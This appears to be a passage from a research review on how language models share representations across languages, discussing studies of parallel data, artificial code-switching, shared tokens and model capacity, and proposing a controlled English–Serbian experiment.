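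In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) added translations for a less similar pair, English and Finnish. They trained four models of 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, with translated pairs making up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the tokens. By the end of training, alignment was about the same in all four. Translations may have made sharing begin earlier, and they slightly reduced the number of language-specific neurons. For example, 496 neurons strongly indicated Finnish in the model without added translations, compared with 398 to 437 in the others. More translations didn't reduce the number further.

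One of their main measures allows for a linear map between the languages, so it could miss the difference between representations that are shared and ones that can only be mapped onto each other. Their counts of language-neutral neurons don't have this problem, and they were also similar across the models. A greater concern is that the 0% model may have seen some translations. Its web text comes from the same collections that Shao and colleagues filtered, where roughly 0.3% of the text was translations. If a small amount is enough, as four tokens were in Othello, adding more translations would have little effect.

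Artificial code-switching has had clearer effects on alignment. In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) used a language model to translate some of the words and sentences in 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese text. Training on the mixed text brought translations closer together, especially across scripts, and the effect lasted through later training on text in one language. An inserted translation appears in the same context as the word it replaces, which isn't a rule people follow when they switch languages in ordinary use. This may explain why Shao and colleagues found only modest effects from code-switching.

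*Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026) also reports that code-switching raised the cosine similarity between translations. It mainly helped pairs with less similar spellings, such as "answer" and "antwoord" in English and Dutch. Pairs with similar spellings, such as "material" and "materiaal", were close even without it. For sentences, the effect was generally weaker between English and Chinese than between English and Dutch, whereas Rooryck and colleagues found the clearest gains between languages with different scripts. The two studies mixed their languages differently, so it is unclear whether script explains the disagreement.

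### Which explanations hold up

A model can share features between languages that have no tokens in common. Serbian in two alphabets and Fake-English both show this, though the Serbian evidence is weaker because a model may have seen the two alphabets side by side. Shared tokens can still help, as they did in Othello and for English and French. They may matter most for a language that has few other links to the rest of the training text.

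Limited capacity is the least convincing general explanation for sharing. Its most distinctive prediction is that larger models share less, but most of the evidence suggests the opposite. Larger models may still lack capacity because they learn more languages and facts, so the explanation is hard to test unless researchers vary model size while keeping the training text fixed.

Bilingual text seems to matter more for exact word choice than for general meaning. This could help explain why a model understands much of a Kikuyu sentence but can hardly write one. However, a shortage of Kikuyu text of any kind would have a similar effect, and nobody has tested this by removing bilingual documents from the training data for a language like Kikuyu.

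Similar usage across languages fits the widest range of failures. It explains why more text and closer grammar improve the match, and why script matters less when a model knows both scripts well. But the equal copies of English show that similar usage isn't sufficient, and cultural defaults are also hard to explain this way. Japanese writers presumably describe pumpkins as green more often than American writers do, so a model that followed usage in each language shouldn't answer "orange" in Japanese. Translated American text or a large English majority in the training data would explain that answer better.

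Sharing failures in real languages can't settle these questions because their possible causes tend to occur together. Amharic has its own script, a grammar far from English, relatively little text and, in many vocabularies, few tokens of its own. Low feature overlap with English could come from any of these. Most of the controlled studies isolate one cause at a time.

The causes could also reinforce each other, which these studies would miss. Scarce text may do little harm to Friulian, which can draw on Italian words and spellings, but a great deal to a language without such a neighbor. To test this, one could train models on English and Serbian, writing the Serbian in either Latin or Cyrillic letters and making it 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the text. If the Cyrillic models shared fewer features across the two languages than the Latin models only at 0.1%, tokens common to both languages would be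 helping mainly where text is scarce.
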